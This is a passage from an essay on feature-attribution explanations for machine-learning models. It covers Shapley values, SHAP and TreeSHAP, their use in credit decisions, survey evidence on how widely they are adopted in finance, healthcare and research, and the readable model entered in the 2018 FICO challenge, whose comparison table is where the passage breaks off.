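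A different model could give 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.30 with A, 0.35 with B and 0.15 with both. Its features don't interact, yet its scores are also −0.20 and −0.15. The two models would treat the applicant's next application differently. Suppose the lender approves anyone at 0.40 or above, and an "unknown" feature is replaced by a typical value. Under the first model, an applicant who brought late payments down to a typical level would rise to 0.45 and get the loan. Reducing debts to a typical level instead would be just enough, at 0.40. Under the second model, either change alone would leave the applicant below the threshold, at 0.35 or 0.30 respectively.

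### What it means to leave a feature out

We can ask what two business partners would earn without the third, but most models cannot run with the income column empty. To get the outputs for "A only" and "neither", we have to replace each missing feature with a substitute value, called the baseline. LIME also needs a baseline, and for photographs it uses grey.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways of defining v(S), the output when the model knows only the features in S. One can fill the gaps from a single reference record. One can fill them from each row of a background data set in turn and average the outputs. Or one can average only over cases that share the applicant's known values, which means estimating the conditional expectation

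v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The second and third agree when the features are statistically independent, but in credit data they rarely are. People with heavy debts, for example, tend to have more late payments. Filling gaps from arbitrary rows can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the scores then depend partly on the model's output for them. Conditional averaging avoids that, but it spreads the scores across correlated features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a linear model in which one feature has a coefficient of zero but still receives as large a conditional score as a feature the model does use.

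The simplest reference is a single record, but someone has to choose it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a row of zeros, an obvious choice, can mislead because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. No adult has a height of zero, and a database could code either gender as 0. Using the average person as the reference makes more sense, because someone of average height then gets a score of zero for height.

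Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to individual predictions seven years before SHAP. To hide a feature, they averaged the model's output over all the feature's possible values, weighted equally. They wanted to fix a fault in earlier general methods, which removed only one feature at a time. The expression "1 OR 1" is true, and it stays true if either 1 is hidden, so these methods give neither 1 any credit for the result. The Shapley value corrects this by considering all subsets of the features. The chance of "true" is 3/4 with both values hidden and 1 with either one known, so each value gets half of the 1/4 difference, or 1/8.

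However, n features have 2ⁿ subsets, or about a million for 20 features, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the scores by sampling. To score income, their algorithm draws a random order of the features and a random record. It then builds two hybrid records, both with the applicant's values for the features before income in that order and the random record's values for the features after it. One hybrid has the applicant's income and the other has the random record's. The difference between the model's outputs on the two hybrids is one sample, and the score is the average over many samples.

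In the worst case, getting 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values takes about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's tests, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but explaining one prediction by one of the models took more than an hour on a medical data set with 279 features. They report that cancer specialists found the explanations very useful, but they don't describe a formal trial.

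### What Lundberg and Lee added

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and released software for it. They made three main contributions, beginning with the observation that many existing methods gave explanations of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the starting value, and the other φs are the scores. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" showed that six methods, including LIME, fit this form. Two of the six, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores backwards through a neural network. The remaining three, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling approach, already used Shapley's equations.

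Lundberg and Lee also adapted a uniqueness theorem from earlier work in game theory, showing that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties together. Local accuracy means that the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. LIME with its usual settings must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency in some cases.

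The theorem has two conditions. It applies only to explanations of the additive form above, and it holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning after someone has decided how to fill the gaps. Filling them differently gives a different game with its own unique answer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the versions in use gave very different results, and concluded that this made the uniqueness claim meaningless. That seems too harsh, because the theorem does settle how to divide a total once the game is fixed. But it doesn't help a lender choose the game, and because it covers only lists of scores, it gives no reason to prefer them to a rule or a counterfactual. In the example of late payments and debts, −0.20 and −0.15 are the unique correct answer, but they don't show the interaction.

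Sundararajan and Najmi proposed fixing a single reference record, a method they called Baseline Shapley, and proved a uniqueness result for that version.

The third contribution was a faster approximation called Kernel SHAP, which is LIME with different weights. It switches features on and off, runs the model and fits a weighted sum, but it drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's measure of nearness with

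π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where M is the number of features, k is how many of them the altered copy keeps, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014. LIME gives little weight to copies that keep almost nothing, because they are far from the original. Kernel SHAP gives them as much weight as copies that keep almost everything. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete copy, which forces the scores to add up to the gap between the two outputs.

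This regression returns the exact Shapley values when fitted to all 2^M copies and approximates them when fitted to a random sample of copies. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, the approximation was more accurate than the older sampling method for the same number of model runs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but to compute them they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to filling in missing features with values from background rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 such rows, a number they describe as common in the official tutorials, and found that drawing a different 100 can change the scores.

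Lundberg and Lee also tested their scores against human intuition with recruits from Amazon's crowd-working site. In one task, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. They divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1. In the other task, 52 people divided $5 that three men had won because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The second man had answered four and the third none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

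This is decent evidence that people who have to divide credit do it roughly as Shapley did, at least in puzzles with two or three inputs. But because the instructions called for a division of credit, the study could not show whether people would have chosen one as an explanation. For the sickness score, "having both symptoms counts for less than having one" is arguably a better explanation than a score of 1 for each symptom.

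### On a scorecard, SHAP and the 1982 method agree

The Federal Reserve Board's two approved methods for choosing reasons both subtract an applicant's points from a group's average. For a scorecard, the Shapley value does the same subtraction the other way round, and the proof takes only a few lines. As before, s_j is the applicant's points for factor j and a_j is the comparison group's average. Fill the gaps from members of that group and average the results. The output when only the factors in S are known is then

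v(S) = (sum of s_k for k in S) + (sum of a_k for k not in S)

When factor j arrives, it replaces a_j with s_j and leaves every other term alone. The output therefore changes by s_j − a_j, whichever factors arrived before it. The average over all orders of a number that never changes is that number, so

φ_j = s_j − a_j

The 1982 shortfall, a_j − s_j, is the same quantity with the opposite sign. So for the imaginary applicant with 175 points, SHAP gives the earlier shortfalls with signs reversed, and the leading reason still depends on the comparison group.

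Lundberg and Lee give the corresponding formula for any linear model, φ_j = w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), and credit it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that, for such models, filling the gaps with the average record gives the same result as averaging over many records. This holds for the points, but not in general for a probability calculated from them, because the curve that converts points into probabilities makes each factor's effect depend on the others. It can also fail with conditional averaging, which would move credit between correlated factors.

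Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, arrived at the Shapley value by trying to explain why a lender declined an applicant. They compared the declined applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would accept, and divided the difference in scores among the factors. This was straightforward for additive models. For two interacting factors, they changed each factor from the accepted value to the declined one, once with the other factor at its accepted value and once at its declined value, and averaged the two effects. They showed that this method was a special case of the Shapley value with a single reference record. Lenders could therefore replace an additive scorecard with a more complicated model and still rank factors by how much each contributed to the applicant's shortfall in score.

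Nair and colleagues still had to choose a reference to compare each applicant with. They say a common practice is to use an applicant with the best or nearly the best value on every factor, but they thought a more typical value, such as the median, was more reasonable. They also considered the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which is what a counterfactual explanation describes.

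In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the reference matters. They simulated credit records, trained a model made of many decision trees, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the applicant in the model's trees. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation left the leading reason unchanged 93.2% of the time. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit. Delinquency was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with the random group. The similar group also had delinquencies but used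 only 27% of their credit on average, so revolving credit became the leading reason. A lender could defend either comparison, since everyone in both groups had narrowly passed.

### TreeSHAP makes exact scores fast

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree sends an applicant through a series of tests, such as whether their income is below £35,000, to a leaf that contains a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presented TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes SHAP values for these models without visiting every subset of features.

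Trees already had a quick method of attribution, which followed the applicant down the branches and credited each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Lundberg and colleagues showed that it was inconsistent, because a feature's credit could fall when the model relied on it more. Suppose a tree gives a patient a risk of 80 for having both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the tree splits on fever first, which raises the average to 40, and then on cough, which raises it to 80. Fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Suppose the risk then rises by 10 for everyone with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. The average goes from 25 to 50 and then, with fever, to 90, so cough's credit falls from 40 to 25. The Shapley value averages over both orders, and cough's score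 rises from 30 to 35.

Computing that average directly is slow. For each subset of features, a program has to go down every tree. At a split on a known feature it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an unknown feature it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. With T trees, at most L leaves per tree and M features, the work grows as

O(T · L · 2^M)

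TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and handles all the subsets together. On every branch it keeps track of the proportion of subsets that would have arrived there, with a separate tally for each size of subset, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. At each leaf it converts the tallies into contributions to the scores. A route to a leaf can involve no more features than the tree has levels, so the number of levels, D, takes over from the number of features:

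O(T · L · D²)

Because of the additivity axiom, the program can then add the scores from separate trees. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features, the first expression is about 10³⁶ and the second about 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a prediction by a model of that size in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced D² to D.

The speed also made it practical to compute interactions, which ordinary scores do not show separately. Lundberg and colleagues defined SHAP interaction values, which separate each feature's own effect from its effects in pairs. For the applicant with late payments and heavy debts, these values are −0.10 for late payments alone, −0.05 for debts alone, and −0.10 for each feature's share of their interaction. This account is complete but longer. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, too many to list in a letter with room for about four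 short reasons.

The arithmetic is "exact" for whichever baseline is chosen. The 2018 algorithm fills gaps using the counts of training records stored in the trees, so the user does not supply a comparison group. Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, takes a background data set. Its running time grows with the number of rows in that set, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that its error is small only when there are many rows. A lender who wants to compare a refused applicant with people who narrowly passed, as the Board suggested in 1982, needs the interventional version.

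Lundberg and colleagues' code became part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two packages for training tree ensembles. People who trained a credit model with either package could then use it to get a score for every feature of every applicant.

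## How common did feature attribution become?

Feature attribution became the most common kind of explanation in UK finance, in studies that showed explanations to doctors, and in machine-learning research up to about 2020. It never fully replaced the alternatives. By 2023 the leading machine-learning conferences were publishing more papers on explanations built from human-recognisable concepts than on attribution, though people who used explanations at work still mostly used attribution.

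### UK financial firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK financial regulator. The 118 firms that replied included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms were using AI, and 81% of those used an explainability method. The two most popular methods were "feature importance", at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%.

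The Bank describes feature importance as a general ranking of features, which makes it a global explanation. The 64% for SHAP is therefore better evidence for attribution in the sense of one score per feature per prediction. That figure may still be slightly too high, since a firm can average SHAP scores over thousands of customers and look only at the resulting ranking.

It is also unclear whether the 64% refers to all the firms using AI or only to those with an explainability method. In the first case, about 57 firms used SHAP. In the second, about 46 did, or 52% of AI users. Either way, most of the firms that used AI were using SHAP seven years after Lundberg and Lee introduced it.

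More than half of the firms used three or more methods, so those that used SHAP usually used other methods too. Some of these may have been LIME or another way of producing scores. The survey also counted firms rather than models. The large UK banks had a median of 39 uses of AI each, and a bank that ran SHAP on one use would count the same as a bank that ran it on all 39.

Firms that had a method for explaining their AI were not necessarily confident that they understood it. Among firms using AI or planning to, 34% said they completely understood the technologies they used, and 46% said they understood them only partially. The Bank of England attributes this partial understanding largely to the use of models bought from other companies.

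AI adoption among UK financial firms rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026. The new figure is from the fourth edition of the Bank of England's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It appears in the headline of Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The 2024 figures for SHAP therefore cover a smaller group of AI users than exists today, and firms that have adopted AI since then may explain their models differently. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, already made up 17% of uses in 2024.

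Surveys of this size are rare outside the UK. Bhatt and colleagues carried out about 50 interviews for their 2020 study of explanation in companies, and they also found that feature importance was the most popular technique.

### What researchers were inventing up to 2020

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted the explanation methods that researchers were proposing. They searched paper titles from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, 312 of which introduced a method for explaining a machine-learning model. They sorted these 312 papers into 14 types of explanation, and a paper could belong to more than one.

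Feature importance scores were the most common type of explanation, at 27%. Heatmaps came next, followed by what Nauta and colleagues call localization. A heatmap colours the parts of an input according to how much they mattered. Localization marks the parts that mattered without showing how much each one mattered, as LIME does when it shows only the patches of a photograph that led to the label "wolf". The other types, which included rules, decision trees, typical examples and explanations in ordinary sentences, were each less common than these three.

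All three of the leading types are forms of feature importance, so the 27% understates attribution's share. But the three percentages can't be added, because the types overlap. The categories are also slightly wider than feature attribution. The heatmaps, for example, include pictures of a neural network's "attention", which may or may not show what drove the prediction. The count still supports the conclusion that attribution led the field, with a share above a quarter.

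Of the 312 papers, 64% explained single predictions, while 30% described some general property of a model, such as which features mattered overall. Another 49 papers applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one, and 82% of those dealt with single predictions.

The papers' dates fit the period in which the meaning of "explainability" is supposed to have narrowed. Only eight of the papers appeared in 2014 or 2015. The number began to rise in 2016, the year LIME was published, and jumped in 2018.

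Nauta and colleagues searched only titles, so they missed papers with "attribution" or "saliency" in the title but none of their search words, and attribution's true share may have been higher. They also classified explanations by form and gave counterfactuals no category of their own, so their figures can't show how common attribution was compared with counterfactuals, the alternative that Wachter and colleagues had proposed for people refused a loan.

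### What researchers showed to doctors

Besides looking at new methods, we can measure a field by which explanations researchers choose to show people. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) collected studies in which researchers did this, in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. In May 2024 they searched five databases and found about 8,200 papers after removing duplicates. They screened titles and abstracts, then read the full texts of the papers that remained.

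The review included 82 healthcare studies in which people with relevant knowledge assessed computer-generated explanations of a real model's predictions. It excluded experiments in which a person secretly played the part of the AI, because real models and explanation methods have limitations that an actor does not. All but two of the 82 studies appeared in 2019 or later.

| Type of explanation | Studies that used it | Studies that used nothing else |
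|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 58 | 36 |
| Information about the data | 20 | 9 |
| Examples, such as similar cases | 14 | 3 |
| Rules | 10 | 4 |
| Counterfactuals | 8 | 2 |

Feature importance appeared in 71% of the studies and was the only type of explanation users received in 44%. Counterfactuals were the rarest type. Only four studies relied entirely on global explanations.

This is the clearest lead for attribution in any of the research samples, and it did not depend on SHAP alone. SHAP was the most common method but appeared in only 17 studies. Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps for image-recognition networks, was second with seven. Medical studies often deal with scans, and 27 of the 82 used images, while 35 used tabular data. A radiologist looking at a coloured patch on an X-ray and a loan officer looking at a list of signed numbers are both reading feature importance, though they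 may not think of these as the same kind of tool.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed published experiments, so their count does not show what hospitals use. It also provides little evidence about patients, because only eight of the studies included people with personal experience of the condition or of the AI's area of focus, while 75 included people with formal medical knowledge, such as doctors, residents and medical students.

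### The conference papers of 2023 and 2024

A newer count of research, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, produced a different result. They collected papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were primarily about explaining machine-learning models, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the aims, methods and contributions of each of the 617 papers selected.

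| Topic | Share of the 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Concept-based explanation | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| Feature attribution and saliency maps | 18% |
| Data attribution | 2% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model using ideas people recognise, such as "striped" for a picture of a zebra. Researchers often look for those ideas in the model's internal quantities. Saliency maps are heatmaps of the input. Data attribution, which traces a prediction to influential training records, was the least common topic.

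The difference between 19% and 18% is about six papers, too few to mean anything here. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so some of its labels are wrong, but 25 answers are too few to estimate how many. Concept-based work leads attribution by about 80 papers, which is harder to dismiss. The first two shares can't be added together to make half the field, because the topics overlap. Many papers on sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into recognisable parts, probably count under both.

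Attribution seems fairly certain to have lost ground between the 2014 to 2020 sample, where its share was 27%, and this one, where it is 18%, but the samples differ too much to show the size of the fall. The earlier sample covered four times as many conferences, was collected by searching titles instead of abstracts, and included only papers with a new method. It also had no category for mechanistic interpretability, and concepts were counted under examples. The real fall may be larger than these figures suggest, since the 18% covers both scores and heatmaps, which Nauta and colleagues counted separately.

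Moshkovitz and colleagues included "interpretability" in their search to catch work that goes by that name, such as mechanistic interpretability, so their 617 papers are not a sample of what researchers call "explainability". Attribution could have a larger share among papers that use "explainability" for their own work. The search words can't fully explain the difference between the two counts, though, because the earlier count also searched for "interpret" and found that attribution was the most common.

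Conference papers are also a poor guide to which methods people use. In the newer sample, 77% proposed a new method, and researchers have less reason to write another paper about a method that already works well enough for its users. A bank that runs TreeSHAP on every loan application adds nothing to the count of papers. The gap between publication and use appears in the same authors' survey of people who had worked with explanation methods, about seven in ten of whom used feature attribution. Of the 617 papers, 46% showed applications in computer vision and 26% in language processing, so the sample has little bearing on models of loan applications or other tabular data.

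### What people meant by "explainability"

Researchers who defined explainability kept it broad. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms that people can understand. That definition covers both MYCIN's rules and an account of a neural network's internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues include just as wide a range of methods, but they treat interpretable models separately and use "explainability" only for explanations made after training. The narrower meaning appears in what people supplied when a customer or regulator asked for explainability.

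Two of the large cloud companies supplied attribution scores. Google Cloud launched a service called Explainable AI in November 2019 that scored each feature's contribution to each prediction. It computed the scores with an approximation of Shapley values or with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a neural network's sensitivity to each feature on the way from a baseline input to the actual input. Amazon followed in December 2020 with SageMaker Clarify, which used Kernel SHAP. Its customers could also set up an "explainability monitor" that tracked attribution scores. The monitor compared how features ranked by attribution in live data with how they had ranked in the training data, and warned of a large change. IBM's 2019 toolkit was an exception because it included neither LIME nor SHAP.

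The same habit appears in official writing. Under the heading "Explainability", the Bank of England named and described only two methods, feature importance and SHAP, although more than half of the firms in its survey used at least three methods. Reporting the two most popular answers was reasonable, but a reader new to the word would conclude that explainability means working out how much each input contributed.

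Haufe and colleagues call attribution the field's predominant paradigm, but they are critics of the popular attribution methods, which gives them some reason to describe it as widespread. Their description fits the UK survey and the healthcare studies well, but not the conference papers of 2023 and 2024, unless "explainable AI" excludes most of the work published as interpretability.

In 2026 attribution is probably still the default for models of tabular data in finance and for explanations that medical researchers test on doctors, though the figures behind both judgements end in 2024. At the main machine-learning conferences it is one topic among several. The meaning of "explainability" may be starting to change along with the research. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast for the financial-risk publication Risk.net, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) talk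 to two quantitative analysts at Barclays about monitoring AI, and the "explainability" in the title refers to mechanistic interpretability.

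## Why did practitioners choose scores over other explanations?

Practitioners mostly chose feature attribution because they could add it to a model they already had, while the alternatives were slow or awkward, or required a different model. Most users were engineers checking their own work, and scores are fairly good for that. But the popularity of the scores does not show that anyone needed them. In 2018, researchers working on credit data built a model that people can read directly, and it was about as accurate as the models that needed explaining.

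### Fifty interviews about explanation at work

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so came from roughly twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. About half of this second group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Partnership members probably think about explanation more than most companies do, so the study may overstate how much companies were using it.

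The data scientists without tools mostly wanted help with debugging. They hoped explanations would "narrow down where things are broken", and one wondered whether a model with 60 features would do as well with five. They also wanted warnings when live data drifted from the training data, reasons to give to customers, and evidence for the internal audits that financial firms must carry out.

The organisations that already used explanations supplied these examples:

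| What the model did | Explanation | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assessed insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Flagged malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Guided cash distribution | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Detected smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Judged the sentiment of posts | Feature importance | Engineers |
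| Checked Medicare applications | Counterfactuals | Engineers |
| Detected objects in images | Adversarial perturbation | Engineers |

Adversarial perturbation means looking for the smallest change to an image that makes the model get it wrong. Bhatt and colleagues chose these eight cases, so six out of eight is not an estimate of how common attribution was. But they also report that feature importance was by far the most popular technique across the whole study, and Shapley values were the most common kind.

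The explanations were for engineers in five of the eight cases and for professionals who worked with the model's output in the other three. None were for borrowers, patients or policyholders. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation, though some had studied them in research. But the study deliberately concentrated on local methods, and in 2024 the Bank of England found that global rankings of features were common.

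Some executives wanted explanations because their company's published AI principles called for them. One research scientist said that "higher-ups" had strongly advised and marketed explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes "became a checkbox". A manager who only needs to meet a requirement has little reason to ask which kind of explanation would help a customer. Any tool that produces a plausible chart is enough, and attribution tools can do that for almost any model.

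One case shows how easily scores fitted into existing work. A company that Bhatt and colleagues call Organization A helped financial institutions explain credit models. The institutions' data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Organization A then generated Shapley values, and risk analysts reviewed them to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. This process did not restrict what kind of model the data scientists could build. Customer support staff could also see each feature's percentage contribution, for example "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The example is awkward because American law restricts how lenders may use age. Applicants did not receive the scores, although Organization A hoped they eventually would.

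The same company found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) heard a similar complaint when they interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. A data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because it gave very different results on each run, and said SHAP was at least consistent, though perhaps still not good enough.

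The tests that organisations applied also favoured SHAP. In three of the eight cases, they judged explanations by whether the scores add up to the model's output. Shapley values guarantee this and LIME does not, so choosing this test nearly settled the choice of method.

### Where the alternatives ran into trouble

An organisation working on insurance, Organization F, wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums. With 100,000 past records, deleting each in turn and retraining would mean training the model 100,000 times. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a driver x and a past record z, the estimate is

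I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a record, and ∇L shows how that error would change with a small change in each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the parameters' effects on the total error depend on one another. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 10,000 parameters it has 100 million entries. Organization F found the calculation too slow to give customers an answer.

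The answers were also poor. Many of the most influential records were outliers, drivers so unusual that they affected the predictions for everyone. This is probably because ∇L(z) tends to be large when the model fits a past record z badly, and it doesn't depend on which driver x is asking. A customer who wanted to see similar drivers would instead have seen the same few outliers as every other customer. More than half of the organisations regarded influence functions as the right tool for tracing a prediction to its training data, but only one had deployed them.

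Counterfactuals had a different problem. Organization C used them on applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, to flag errors and explain how to correct them. Its software looked for the record c that solves

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

where d is the distance between two records. Nothing in this formula requires c to be possible. The nearest record with a different outcome might belong to someone ten years younger, or to someone who has had a job for longer than they have been an adult. Organization C used the training data to steer the search towards realistic records, and built an interface in which experts could rule out impossible changes. This works, but someone has to write down the constraints for each new use, and an attribution method will run without them.

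Organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that counterfactuals interested them because they are flexible and easy for end users to understand. Counterfactuals, the explanations best suited to a refused applicant, were therefore less widely adopted than scores mainly because they took more engineering. Even so, Organization C's clients wanted a single "explainability score" for comparing models.

Attribution worked much less well on images. Organization B analysed video of drivers' faces and used heatmaps to see which parts of the picture its models relied on. On small sets of videos, the heatmaps helped engineers work out why a model had detected a smile that was not there. But the engineers could not combine heatmaps from 100 million frames into a general account of the model's mistakes. A given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, so its average score is meaningless.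 Averages are more useful for loan applications, where income is in the same column for every applicant, and Organization A planned to use them to show risk analysts which features mattered most among all the people refused a loan.

### Thirty-four people and their reasons

In a 2026 survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used explanation methods on finished models why they had chosen those methods. Respondents could give more than one answer.

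| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% | 24 |
| Chose a method that was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Chose a popular method | 47.1% | 16 |
| Chose a method backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 10 |
| Chose a method with a user-friendly interface | 23.5% | 8 |
| Had compliance with regulations as a goal | 8.8% | 3 |

A popular method attracts tutorials and bug fixes, which make it easier to use and therefore more popular. If practitioners choose methods for their ease of use and popularity, an early lead could last for years whether or not the method is the best. SHAP had such a lead, with free software from the start.

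The survey's percentages support this account less directly than they seem to. Respondents explained why they had chosen a specific method "within the chosen class", so someone who answered "easy to implement" may have been explaining why they used SHAP instead of LIME, rather than why they used attribution instead of counterfactuals. The answers also include those of the ten respondents, out of 34, who did not use attribution. The 24 who did use it named 16 different techniques, so they had not simply settled on one popular tool.

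Most of the respondents were also not practitioners in the ordinary sense, since twenty-four worked in academia and only six in industry. One of the paper's lead researchers, Srinivas (2026), describes them in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* as researchers in explainable AI "across academia and industry".

This matters most for the last row of the table, where only three of the 34 mentioned regulation. University researchers don't have to comply with lending rules, so they might not mention regulation even if it had pushed practitioners towards scores. The count is also so small that, even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 23%. Hong and colleagues, who interviewed only people in industry, including several at banks, report that "a very large proportion" named compliance as a main reason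 for wanting interpretability. Data scientists in the Bhatt study also mentioned regulation, both for explaining decisions to customers and for internal audits.

The 8.8% figure is evidence against the idea that everyone who runs SHAP is thinking of a regulator, but it provides little evidence about banks. It also doesn't rule out an indirect effect, in which regulated firms created demand for scores, companies built good software to meet it, and researchers then adopted that software because it was easy to use.

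### Columns that already have names

People can understand an attribution only if the thing it scores has a name. A loan officer can understand "Late payments: −0.09" because someone has already decided what counts as a late payment and given it a column, but nobody can make sense of "Pixel 48,210: −0.0003". With tabular data, people do much of the explaining before the model exists. Hong and colleagues found that some model builders in heavily regulated industries work with auditors at the start of a project to write a white paper on what each feature means and why using it is lawful.

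Organization B even created columns for data that had none. To detect drowsy drivers, it trained separate neural networks to recognise signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then fed their outputs into a simple model. Anyone could then see which signs had led to a warning, though the networks that recognised them remained opaque.

Tabular data also suited the software. TreeSHAP explains tree ensembles in a fraction of a second, and gradient boosting, which builds such ensembles, had a 32% share in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. Many of the organisations in the Bhatt study still used older techniques such as logistic regression. One research scientist in the study thought general-purpose tools like SHAP were "likely overkill" for some of these models.

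Named columns explain why attribution worked so well in finance, but not why lenders chose it over other explanations. Rules and counterfactuals benefit from named columns just as much. A rule such as "Refuse if there are three or more late payments" is at least as clear as a score of −0.09. Readable models benefit most, because a person can follow a model's arithmetic only if they know what its inputs mean. If anything, lenders had the least need for SHAP on the kind of data where it became standard.

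### The FICO challenge of 2018

The credit-scoring company FICO provided a good test of that idea in April 2018, when it announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with academics from Berkeley, Oxford, MIT and other universities. Teams received about 10,000 anonymised applications from American homeowners for credit secured on their homes, each with 23 features. They had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half of the borrowers did.

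A team led by Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University entered a model designed to be interpretable. The model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, and scores each group separately.

One group contains a single feature, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk on which low values are bad. The model adds points for each threshold that the value falls below. A borrower with an estimate of 33 falls below all four thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) and receives

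0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799

where the last number is a constant for anyone whose estimate is not missing. The points for a threshold can never be negative, so a worse estimate can never make the borrower look safer. The model then converts the group's points into a probability of default, in this case 81.9%. Finally, it combines the ten probabilities:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

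Each r_k is the probability from one group, α_k is that group's weight, b is a constant, and σ is the function that converts any number into a probability. The team put the whole calculation on a web page where visitors could change the 23 values and click on any group to see its arithmetic.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) later compared this model with standard ones. It tested each standard model twice, once on the original columns and once on columns cut at thresholds like those above. Accuracy is the share of borrowers that a model classified correctly. AUC is the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

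| Model | Accuracy, original columns | Accuracy, with thresholds | AUC, with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's readable model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
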